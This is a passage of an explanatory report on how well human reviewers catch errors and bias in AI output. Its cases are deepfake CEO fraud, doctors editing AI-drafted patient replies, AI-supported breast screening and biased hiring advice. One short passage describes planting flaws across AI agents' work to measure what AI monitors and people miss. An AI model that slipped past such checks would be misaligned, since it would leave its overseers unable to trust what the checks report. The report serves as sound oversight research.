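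A more recent case shows how fraudsters try to defeat such checks. In November 2026, US authorities announced charges against three men accused of stealing $129 million by using AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers. According to Woollacott's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (2026), the fake chief executive would ask an employee, usually in accounts, for help with a confidential transaction and refer them to a lawyer at a large international firm, whom the group also impersonated. One of the men allegedly kept a script headed "Lawyer Call", written to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues. *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (Information Age, 2026), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars, reports that the indictment lists losses of $4.8 million at a Missouri hospital system, $2.7 million at a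 Rhode Island bank and $11.6 million at a British fintech company. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The fake lawyer gives the employee someone to check with, and the demand for secrecy keeps the employee from consulting a colleague who might object. Calling the lawyer back exposes the fraud only if the employee finds the law firm's number independently. Genuine takeovers also involve secrecy, so an employee can't be expected to judge on the spot whether a request for it is legitimate. The company therefore has to decide in advance that no deal is too confidential to share with the second approver.

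Training staff to follow a call-back rule is a clearer task than training them to spot fakes. Staff need to know the rule, practise it and feel able to apply it to someone senior. An employer can test this by sending realistic payment requests and counting how many staff approve without calling back. The clerk is also more likely to insist on the rule if the real finance chief has already told everyone that a call-back will never annoy him.

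## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A doctor edits the draft before sending it, and her review is often the last safeguard. She mostly has to find errors by reading, whereas the manager in the payment example can expose a fraud with one phone call.

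### Four faulty drafts out of 18

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested that safeguard in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
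- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of checking would overestimate how well its review works.

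The doctors sent between two and three faulty replies each, on average. In a survey after the task, 95% still agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

In the residual-risk arithmetic, coverage was complete and the detection rate was about one-third. Doctors might be more careful with real patients than in a simulation. But Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts made the doctors less vigilant, and this effect could be stronger in practice if errors are rarer than in the study, where more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

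### How editing differs from writing

A doctor who edits an AI draft starts from the AI's answer instead of having to decide for herself what is wrong with the patient. In a 2024 study by Mass General Brigham, six cancer doctors answered questions from invented patients, then edited GPT-4's answers to the same questions. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the doctors' own replies. Some of this may have been an improvement, since the doctors often kept GPT-4's educational material. But Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, a summary by the research group, treats it as early evidence of anchoring, in which a first answer biases later judgements towards it. The group also found that GPT-4's errors tended to come more from misjudging how urgent a case was than from wrong medical facts.

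The draft a doctor starts from matters most when the right reply is a question. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated that 36% of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from three small language models without special instructions. Medical assessments appeared in 89% of those drafts and 34% of clinicians' replies. A doctor editing such a draft therefore often has to notice, without any prompt on the screen, that a question is missing.

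Omissions are also hard to detect with software. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions.

Writing from scratch doesn't prevent omissions, though. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. One surgeon said that writing from scratch made her keep wondering what she had forgotten. Yet other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited answers as more complete, more accurate and less likely to cause harm. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters.

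A comparison of hospital summaries is less favourable to AI drafts. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries written by either an AI or a physician. Senior doctors judged the edited versions equal in overall quality but found slightly more false content, most of it minor, in those that began as AI drafts.

### Where the saved time comes from

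Sharma and colleagues also timed the surgeons, who took 52 seconds to write an answer themselves and 28 seconds when they started from a draft. They changed only 24% of the drafts, and those took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch. The unchanged drafts must therefore have taken about 21 seconds each, which is enough time to read about 60 words but hardly enough to look anything up.

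Nearly all the saving therefore came from drafts that the surgeons accepted unchanged. The saving is real if those drafts were right, and most of them probably were. However, one surgeon who would have advised waiting two weeks before hair washing left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

A doctor who edited each draft into the reply she would have written herself would save much less. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that drafts from the best models they tested would reduce a clinician's edits by about 25%, and drafts from another clinician would reduce them by 24%. Much of the remaining editing therefore reflects differences between doctors, which a more accurate model would not remove. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies of doctors working with language models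 and found no overall difference in time.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls not checking the most common way of saving time with AI, and offers a simple model of what it costs. Suppose a share *q* of drafts contain an error, and it takes *k* minutes on average to find one. A reviewer who checks for *t* minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/*k*). Repairing it takes *r* minutes, while an error that gets through costs somebody *h* minutes later. The total is lowest when

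*t* = *k* × ln(*q* / *q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k* / (*h* − *r*).

If *q* is below *q*₀, checking isn't worth the effort. Above *q*₀, a reviewer who follows the formula lets errors through in a share *q*₀ of drafts however good the AI is, so a better AI only shortens her work.

Lijo's example uses *k* = 5, *r* = 10 and *h* = 600, which makes *q*₀ about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the best check takes about 12 minutes. A reviewer who believes only 1% are faulty will check for less than a minute and let errors through in 8.5% of drafts. She appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once later costs are included. These numbers suit a business report better than a short message to a patient. The model also assumes that the reviewer cares about the later cost as much as her own time, which is harder when her inbox is full and she may never hear about the error.

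### When a person and an AI do worse together

The best-known evidence on combining people with AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

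People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Adding a person made performance worse when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54), but the combination beat both when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46).

In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

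Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022–23. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

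The cataract study fits the first half of this pattern, since surgeons with drafts did better than surgeons without them. Sharma and colleagues did not get separate ratings for the unedited drafts, so their study can't show whether editing improved them.

These averages don't justify dropping the review. A doctor's review could still be worthwhile if her rewording made a hundred replies slightly worse but she stopped one that told a parent to wait out a child's ketoacidosis. In the Mass General Brigham study, 7.1% of GPT-4's drafts could have put a patient at risk if sent unedited, mostly because they did not tell the patient to seek urgent care. The averages do suggest giving the doctor a narrower job than polishing every draft. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this exploratory comparison can't establish the cause. A clinic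 could try dividing the work this way by having a doctor or nurse decide how urgent a message is before the draft appears.

### What a reviewer needs

A useful review takes time, which drafting tools can use up as well as save. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages received no response. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and the unneeded drafts added to what they had to review.

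Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but only partly. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians deleted this, and the one who left it in was the least experienced, though this was a single error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

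The reviewer also needs the patient's record, preferably next to the draft. She can't tell that a reply names the wrong dose unless she can see the right one. In Lijo's model, if making the record easy to consult halves the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of faulty replies that get through falls from 0.85% to 0.42%.

Finally, the doctor must be able to reject the draft. In the cataract study, surgeons who strongly disagreed with a draft usually deleted it and wrote their own answer. Doctors normally have this authority, but Sharma and colleagues suggest that nurses or patient counsellors could check routine replies and pass risky ones to a doctor. A nurse in that role would need clear permission to stop a message.

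The doctors in Biro's study were qualified and free to rewrite any draft, but they missed most of the errors. A clinic that meets all four conditions therefore still has to measure whether its doctors catch errors.

### Planting errors in the daily queue

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly score is too low must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Many countries require such systems. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) warns that unrealistic images could make these systems less effective.

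A clinic could do the same with messages from invented patients, so that no real patient receives a faulty reply or waits longer for a good one:

1. A doctor who isn't being tested writes the messages and puts one realistic error in each draft.
2. The software mixes them into the reviewers' normal queues without marking them.
3. When a reviewer presses send, the software holds the reply and records whether the error is still there.
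4. The reviewer then learns that it was a test and sees what she missed.

Suppose the clinic plants 60 errors over three months, half of them false statements and half omissions, such as a missing instruction to go to hospital.

| Planted error | Planted | Corrected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 30 | 26 | 87% |
| Omission | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| All | 60 | 36 | 60% |

The clinic can use these rates to estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose the reviewers also corrected 26 false statements and 20 omissions that had not been planted in those months. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 26 / 0.87 = 30 false statements and 20 / 0.33 = 60 omissions, so about four false statements and 40 omissions reached patients. Using the overall rate of 60% would have given an estimate of only 31 missed errors instead of 44, because it combines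 the low rate for omissions with the much higher rate for false statements.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 30 planted omissions. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 51%, so between about 19 and 84 omissions may have got through. Scores for individual reviewers are even less certain. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run has an 18% chance of catching no more than two out of six.

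The result also depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A clinic should record such false alarms too, since a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting every draft.

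If some drafts go out without review, the clinic should plant errors among those as well. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies whose AI agents do much of the work. The companies would plant flaws across all the agents' activity and measure the share that neither AI monitors nor people catch. That share depends on both how much of the activity is checked and how often the checks catch flaws.

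The clinic in the example would gain little from more proofreading for false statements. It could instead tell the model what a good reply contains, which in Seegmiller and colleagues' tests raised the share of drafts asking about symptoms from 2% to 26%. Planting another 30 omissions would show only whether reviewers had become better at finding gaps, not whether the new drafts had fewer of them. To measure that, a doctor would have to compare a random sample of unedited drafts with the patients' messages and records.

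## Structured human review in AI-supported breast screening

Breast-screening programmes find out about many of the cancers they miss, because these often cause symptoms or show up on a later scan, whereas a clinic that uses AI to draft replies may have to plant errors to find out what its doctors miss. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, which included more than 100,000 women, used missed cancers that were found later to test a way of dividing work between AI and radiologists.

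### Two readers for every scan

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a small gain for twice the reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

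In the region where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, and so probably catches less than they would by reading the scan independently. Either radiologist can refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

### How the AI's score divided the work

In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. The review then worked as follows:

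1. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans that scored 10 went to two.
2. The radiologist, who could see the score, read the scan without any marks on it.
3. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist then looked at any areas that the software had marked as suspicious.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the scan to a consensus meeting.

Radiologists were instructed to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the software failed to produce a score, the scan got ordinary double reading.

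The table shows what radiologists found in the AI-supported group among the first 80,000 women in the trial.

| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reading of the low-scoring scans would probably have added little. The 0.44 extra cancers in the meta-analysis are roughly 9% of what a single reader might find. If a second reader had found 9% more cancers among scans scoring 1 to 9, that would have been about three more cancers from 36,815 extra readings.

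### What the trial found

After each scan, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. Neither the woman nor the staff who took her X-rays knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did. Each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read, so the same 16 people read scans from both groups. Only 0.2% of women opted out, so the results are a good guide to ordinary screening at that site.

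Lång and colleagues checked the results for the first 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if radiologists in the AI-supported group were finding only three cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual five. The radiologists were finding 6.1 per 1,000, and had made 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. At 50 readings an hour, that would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, though nobody measured the actual time.

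The full results are from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), and the counts are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
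| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given the saving in work. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is unlikely to be much worse than double reading. It does not show that AI prevents interval cancers, although ecancer's report implies that it does. Even the upper end of the range would mean only about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

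The share of cancers found at screening rose by a statistically significant amount with AI. Radiologists found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light more than two years later, or never. Screening is meant to find dangerous cancers early, but it leads to needless treatment when it finds cancers that would never have caused harm.

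In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous. The full trial is more reassuring because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer or needless treatment.

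The trial also tested the scores, the marks and the allocation of readers together. The allocation accounts for nearly all the saved work, but the marks may account for most of the extra cancers detected, so a hospital that adopted only the allocation rule could not assume it would detect more cancers. The results come from one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of X-ray machine.

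### Where the allocation rule is weak

A second reader is most useful on scans where the first reader is likely to miss a cancer, and these are not always the scans with the highest AI scores. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, did. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version raised the share of screen-detected cancers scoring 10 from 87.1% to 93.5% but left the share of interval cancers almost unchanged, at 44.5%. Under the MASAI rule, which assigns a second reader only to scans scoring 10, more than half of the scans with cancers that screening tends to miss would still get only one reader.

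The rule also depends on a score of 10 meaning the same thing everywhere. The developers calibrated the software to give that score to about a tenth of scans, but only 7% of the women in the Swedish trial got it. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 12 British sites ran Google's mammography AI on current scans without using it for patient care. The scores differed enough from those in earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating. A screening programme would have to keep checking how many scans its rule sends to a second reader and how many cancers turn up among the rest.

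### What staff who check free text don't have

MASAI's review was structured in four ways that checks on AI-written text usually are not.

| | MASAI | Typical check of AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to recall the woman | Find anything false, missing or badly judged |
| Reviewers | Breast radiologists, 12 of the 16 reading at least 5,000 scans a year | People who may know the subject but have seldom practised finding AI errors |
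| Escalation | A score of 10 brings in a second reader | The reviewer decides whether to ask a colleague |
| Later evidence of misses | Interval cancers | Complaints, if anyone notices the error |

The narrow task is probably the hardest of these to reproduce. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this may be one reason AI helped in trials of mammography and colonoscopy but not in a trial by Goh and colleagues, where 50 physicians scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. It can't be the whole explanation, since physicians in Pakistan who had training in AI gained 27.5 points from a language model on similar cases.

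Escalation is easier to copy. A press office could require a second person to check every draft that contains a statistic, and a clinic could do the same for every reply that mentions a dose. But these rules may work less well than the Swedish one, which gave 7% of scans a second reader and so covered 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. The clinic's rule, for example, may miss a reply that fails to send a patient to hospital, because that reply may not mention a dose.

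### Radiologists who followed wrong scores

Before the Swedish results came out, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, gave strong reason to doubt that radiologists could supervise AI. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast findings, with a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

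| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but it can't show how often this harms patients, because the researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers. As in the first Lahore trial, part of each gap may come from losing the benefit of correct advice. Unlike the AI in this experiment, the software in MASAI did not supply the answer the radiologist had to give.

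*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues that challenges the Swedish design more directly. Ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A low AI score in MASAI could similarly reassure a radiologist when a cancer is present.

A system can have this effect and still do more good than harm. Suppose the AI misses one cancer in ten. A 32-point drop in detection of those cancers lowers the overall detection rate by 3.2 points, which a 3.6-point gain on the other nine-tenths would offset. The study deliberately included many AI errors, so it gives little idea of the balance in practice. MASAI measured that balance directly, with the AI making errors at its natural rate.

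Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists and designed the review to use that influence. They thought a high score would make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer, and a low score would make them less likely to raise a false alarm. Because the rate of false positives did not change, they concluded that the AI had not introduced a harmful bias. But that rate doesn't measure how many cancers radiologists overlooked because of a low score, so the later figures on interval cancers are better evidence. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists may rely on the AI too much once they believe it is safe.

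The requirement for experience probably helped. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings reduced the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, while the most experienced readers' share did not change. The study had only nine readers and 20 scans, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, and Dratsch's experiment found the bias even in very experienced radiologists.

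Radiologists also make the opposite mistake of overruling the AI when it is right. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI on past scans of 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration under each centre's rules. They cut the share of healthy women recalled from 11.8% to 3.2%, but they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. In 80 of these cases, doctors had originally found the cancer only between screenings or at the next round.

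The readers often had good reason to overrule the AI. It had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location. The extra disagreements took time to settle. At one centre, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158, although Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still have fallen by 36%.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Even if AI-supported review works at first, radiologists might gradually become worse at reading scans without help. The main evidence for this concern comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

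Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study shows that detection fell after AI was introduced, but it can't show that AI caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but others may remain. Zhou also notes that they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

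A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared after adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy.

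Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. That would explain both results, but the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order, so extra practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

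The same Swedish radiologists read scans with AI and in the comparison group, so if using AI had weakened their skills, the trial could have made the AI look better than it was. There is no sign of this, since without AI they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the programme's usual rate before the trial. But recruitment lasted only 20 months, and the radiologists kept reading some scans without AI throughout.

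In a screening programme that uses AI for every scan, radiologists would lose regular practice at reading without it. The programme could keep some of that practice by randomly choosing a share of sessions for double reading without AI. This would take up some of the time AI saves, but it would show whether the radiologists were finding fewer cancers on their own than they used to.

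## Human oversight of biased hiring and lending recommendations

Employers rarely learn that they rejected the wrong person, because they don't see how well that person would have done the job, whereas a cancer that a radiologist misses is often found later. To learn whether people correct a biased AI, researchers therefore have to control its advice themselves, as they did in two large experiments.

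### Fair and unfair advice for 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, ran the larger study in the summer of 2023. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) examined whether human overseers stop a discriminatory AI, and whether biased overseers undo the benefits of a fair one.

The researchers began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, which stood in for doing a job. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, which stood in for creditworthiness. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview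 score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The human resources professionals decided whom to hire and the bankers decided whom to lend to, and both earned more if the person they chose did well. About a third had no AI advice, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic AI that it used gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

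This warning did not measurably change how often people followed the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, participants picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, whichever AI they used, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, participants who had used the generic AI rated it just as fair as the other participants rated the fair AI.

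Bankers resisted the generic AI and the fair AI equally, so a sense of fairness can't explain why they resisted the generic one. Self-interest can't explain it either, because bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid about 110 units on average, and they would have received about 120 if they had followed its advice.

The AI influenced individual choices only weakly, but it still shifted the overall pattern. Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women, while the generic AI moved choices towards men and increased discrimination against Italians. The JRC's accounts differ on how far the gender effect went. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports an overall bias against women. The full report's detailed analysis finds a smaller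 bias against men overall and a bias against women among male professionals.

Participants also brought their own biases. Before seeing any applicants, they stated what kind of person they preferred, and only 17% called gender irrelevant and 10% nationality. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences affected choices about as much with either AI as without one. German professionals were biased against Italians when they worked alone, and the fair AI did not change that. Italian professionals showed no such bias alone, but became biased against Italians when they used the generic AI.

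The setting was artificial because participants judged people on six coarse characteristics and no real job or loan was at stake. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said the experiment resembled their work but doubted that an AI could grade an interview. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, even when they noticed that a recommendation favoured certain people. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Reviewers can have formal authority to reject a recommendation without seeing that as part of their job.

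### Résumés with a recommendation attached

People followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States, who screened résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview.

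Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two were White men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate lacked the right qualifications, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. The only real decision was therefore which of the four qualified men to leave out.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

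| AI advice | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Scenarios in which participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49.3% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9.3% |

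When the AI was moderately biased, people reproduced its preferences almost exactly. When the bias was severe, they resisted slightly but still followed the AI's recommendations 90.4% of the time. Because three of the four qualified men were always chosen for interviews, this rate corresponds to interviews for about 95% of White candidates and 55% of the others.

Thinking poorly of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. When the AI was severely biased towards non-White candidates, those who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to select mostly White candidates for a high-status job than with no advice.

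The two experiments measured different things, so 55% and 90% are not directly comparable, but some of the difference is probably real. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little besides the AI's recommendations to separate the candidates, and nobody had told them that the AI was biased. Most of them also had little or no experience of hiring, which may matter. The JRC's participants could see how the applicants differed and had just stated their own preferences. A recruiter who has one afternoon to read a hundred similar résumés is probably closer to the situation in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

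### Taking a bias test first

Wilson and colleagues also tested an awareness measure, the implicit association test, in which people press keys to sort words and pictures into categories as quickly as they can. Someone who sorts faster when White people and high status share a key supposedly associates the two. Employers often use such tests in unconscious-bias training. The researchers randomly assigned participants to take a five-minute version either before or after screening résumés.

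University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% among those who took the test first, but the results support a narrower claim. Taking the test first appeared to increase preference for Black candidates by 13.0% and Hispanic candidates by 12.7% for high-status jobs. For Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% fall in preference for low-status jobs. The overall relationship between job status and task order was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between particular groups was.

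These figures also combine scenarios with biased advice, balanced advice and no advice, so the test may have made people's choices less stereotypical in general without helping them resist biased advice. Even a 13-point change would be much smaller than the 41-point shift that severely biased advice caused in high-status jobs.

People's test scores did not help predict their choices, so if the test helped, it may simply have reminded them that stereotypes exist. Wilson and colleagues suggest other reminders might work too. Participants screened the résumés straight after the test, whereas a recruiter might do so months after a course. The experiment therefore gives some reason to try reminding people when they are making a decision, but little reason to rely on an annual bias course.

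### Defensible decisions that add up to a gap

In both experiments, the researchers found the bias by comparing many choices, but a reviewer at work usually sees one application at a time. The recruiter in the Assist toolkit reviewed applications this way and found every score plausible.

Suppose 500 men and 500 equally qualified women apply for jobs at a large company. An AI tool scores them out of 100 and recommends an interview for anyone with at least 60. It has learned from past decisions that favoured men, and it takes three points off every woman's score. The reason it displays is always true and never mentions gender. Four of the files look like this:

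| Applicant | Score without the bias | AI's score | Reason displayed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 61 | 58 | 14-month gap in employment | Reject |
| Ben | 61 | 61 | Six years' relevant experience | Interview |
| Carla | 72 | 69 | Strong technical skills | Interview |
| David | 55 | 55 | Little relevant experience | Reject |

The reviewer sees only the last three columns. She checks Anna's file and finds that the employment gap is real and the score is below the threshold, so she agrees with the rejection. Carla's interview reassures her that the tool treats women fairly. Comparing Anna's file with Ben's might make her suspicious, but people have different strengths, and one odd pair is weak evidence of bias.

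The bias changes the outcome only for women who would have scored 60, 61 or 62.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would score 63 or more without the bias | 100 | 100 |
| Would score 60 to 62 | 50 | 50 |
| Would score below 60 | 350 | 350 |
| Recommended for interview | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) |

The tool rejects 400 women, 350 of whom would have missed the threshold even without the bias. A reviewer who opens one of their files at random has a seven in eight chance of seeing a correct decision, and the wrongly rejected files look just like the others. But if the tool were unbiased, a gap this large between the groups would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

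A recruiter could miss bias in AI hiring recommendations even with the time, experience, information and authority that doctors need to check AI drafts, because no single file contains the evidence. A second reviewer could miss it for the same reason.

### Counting by group

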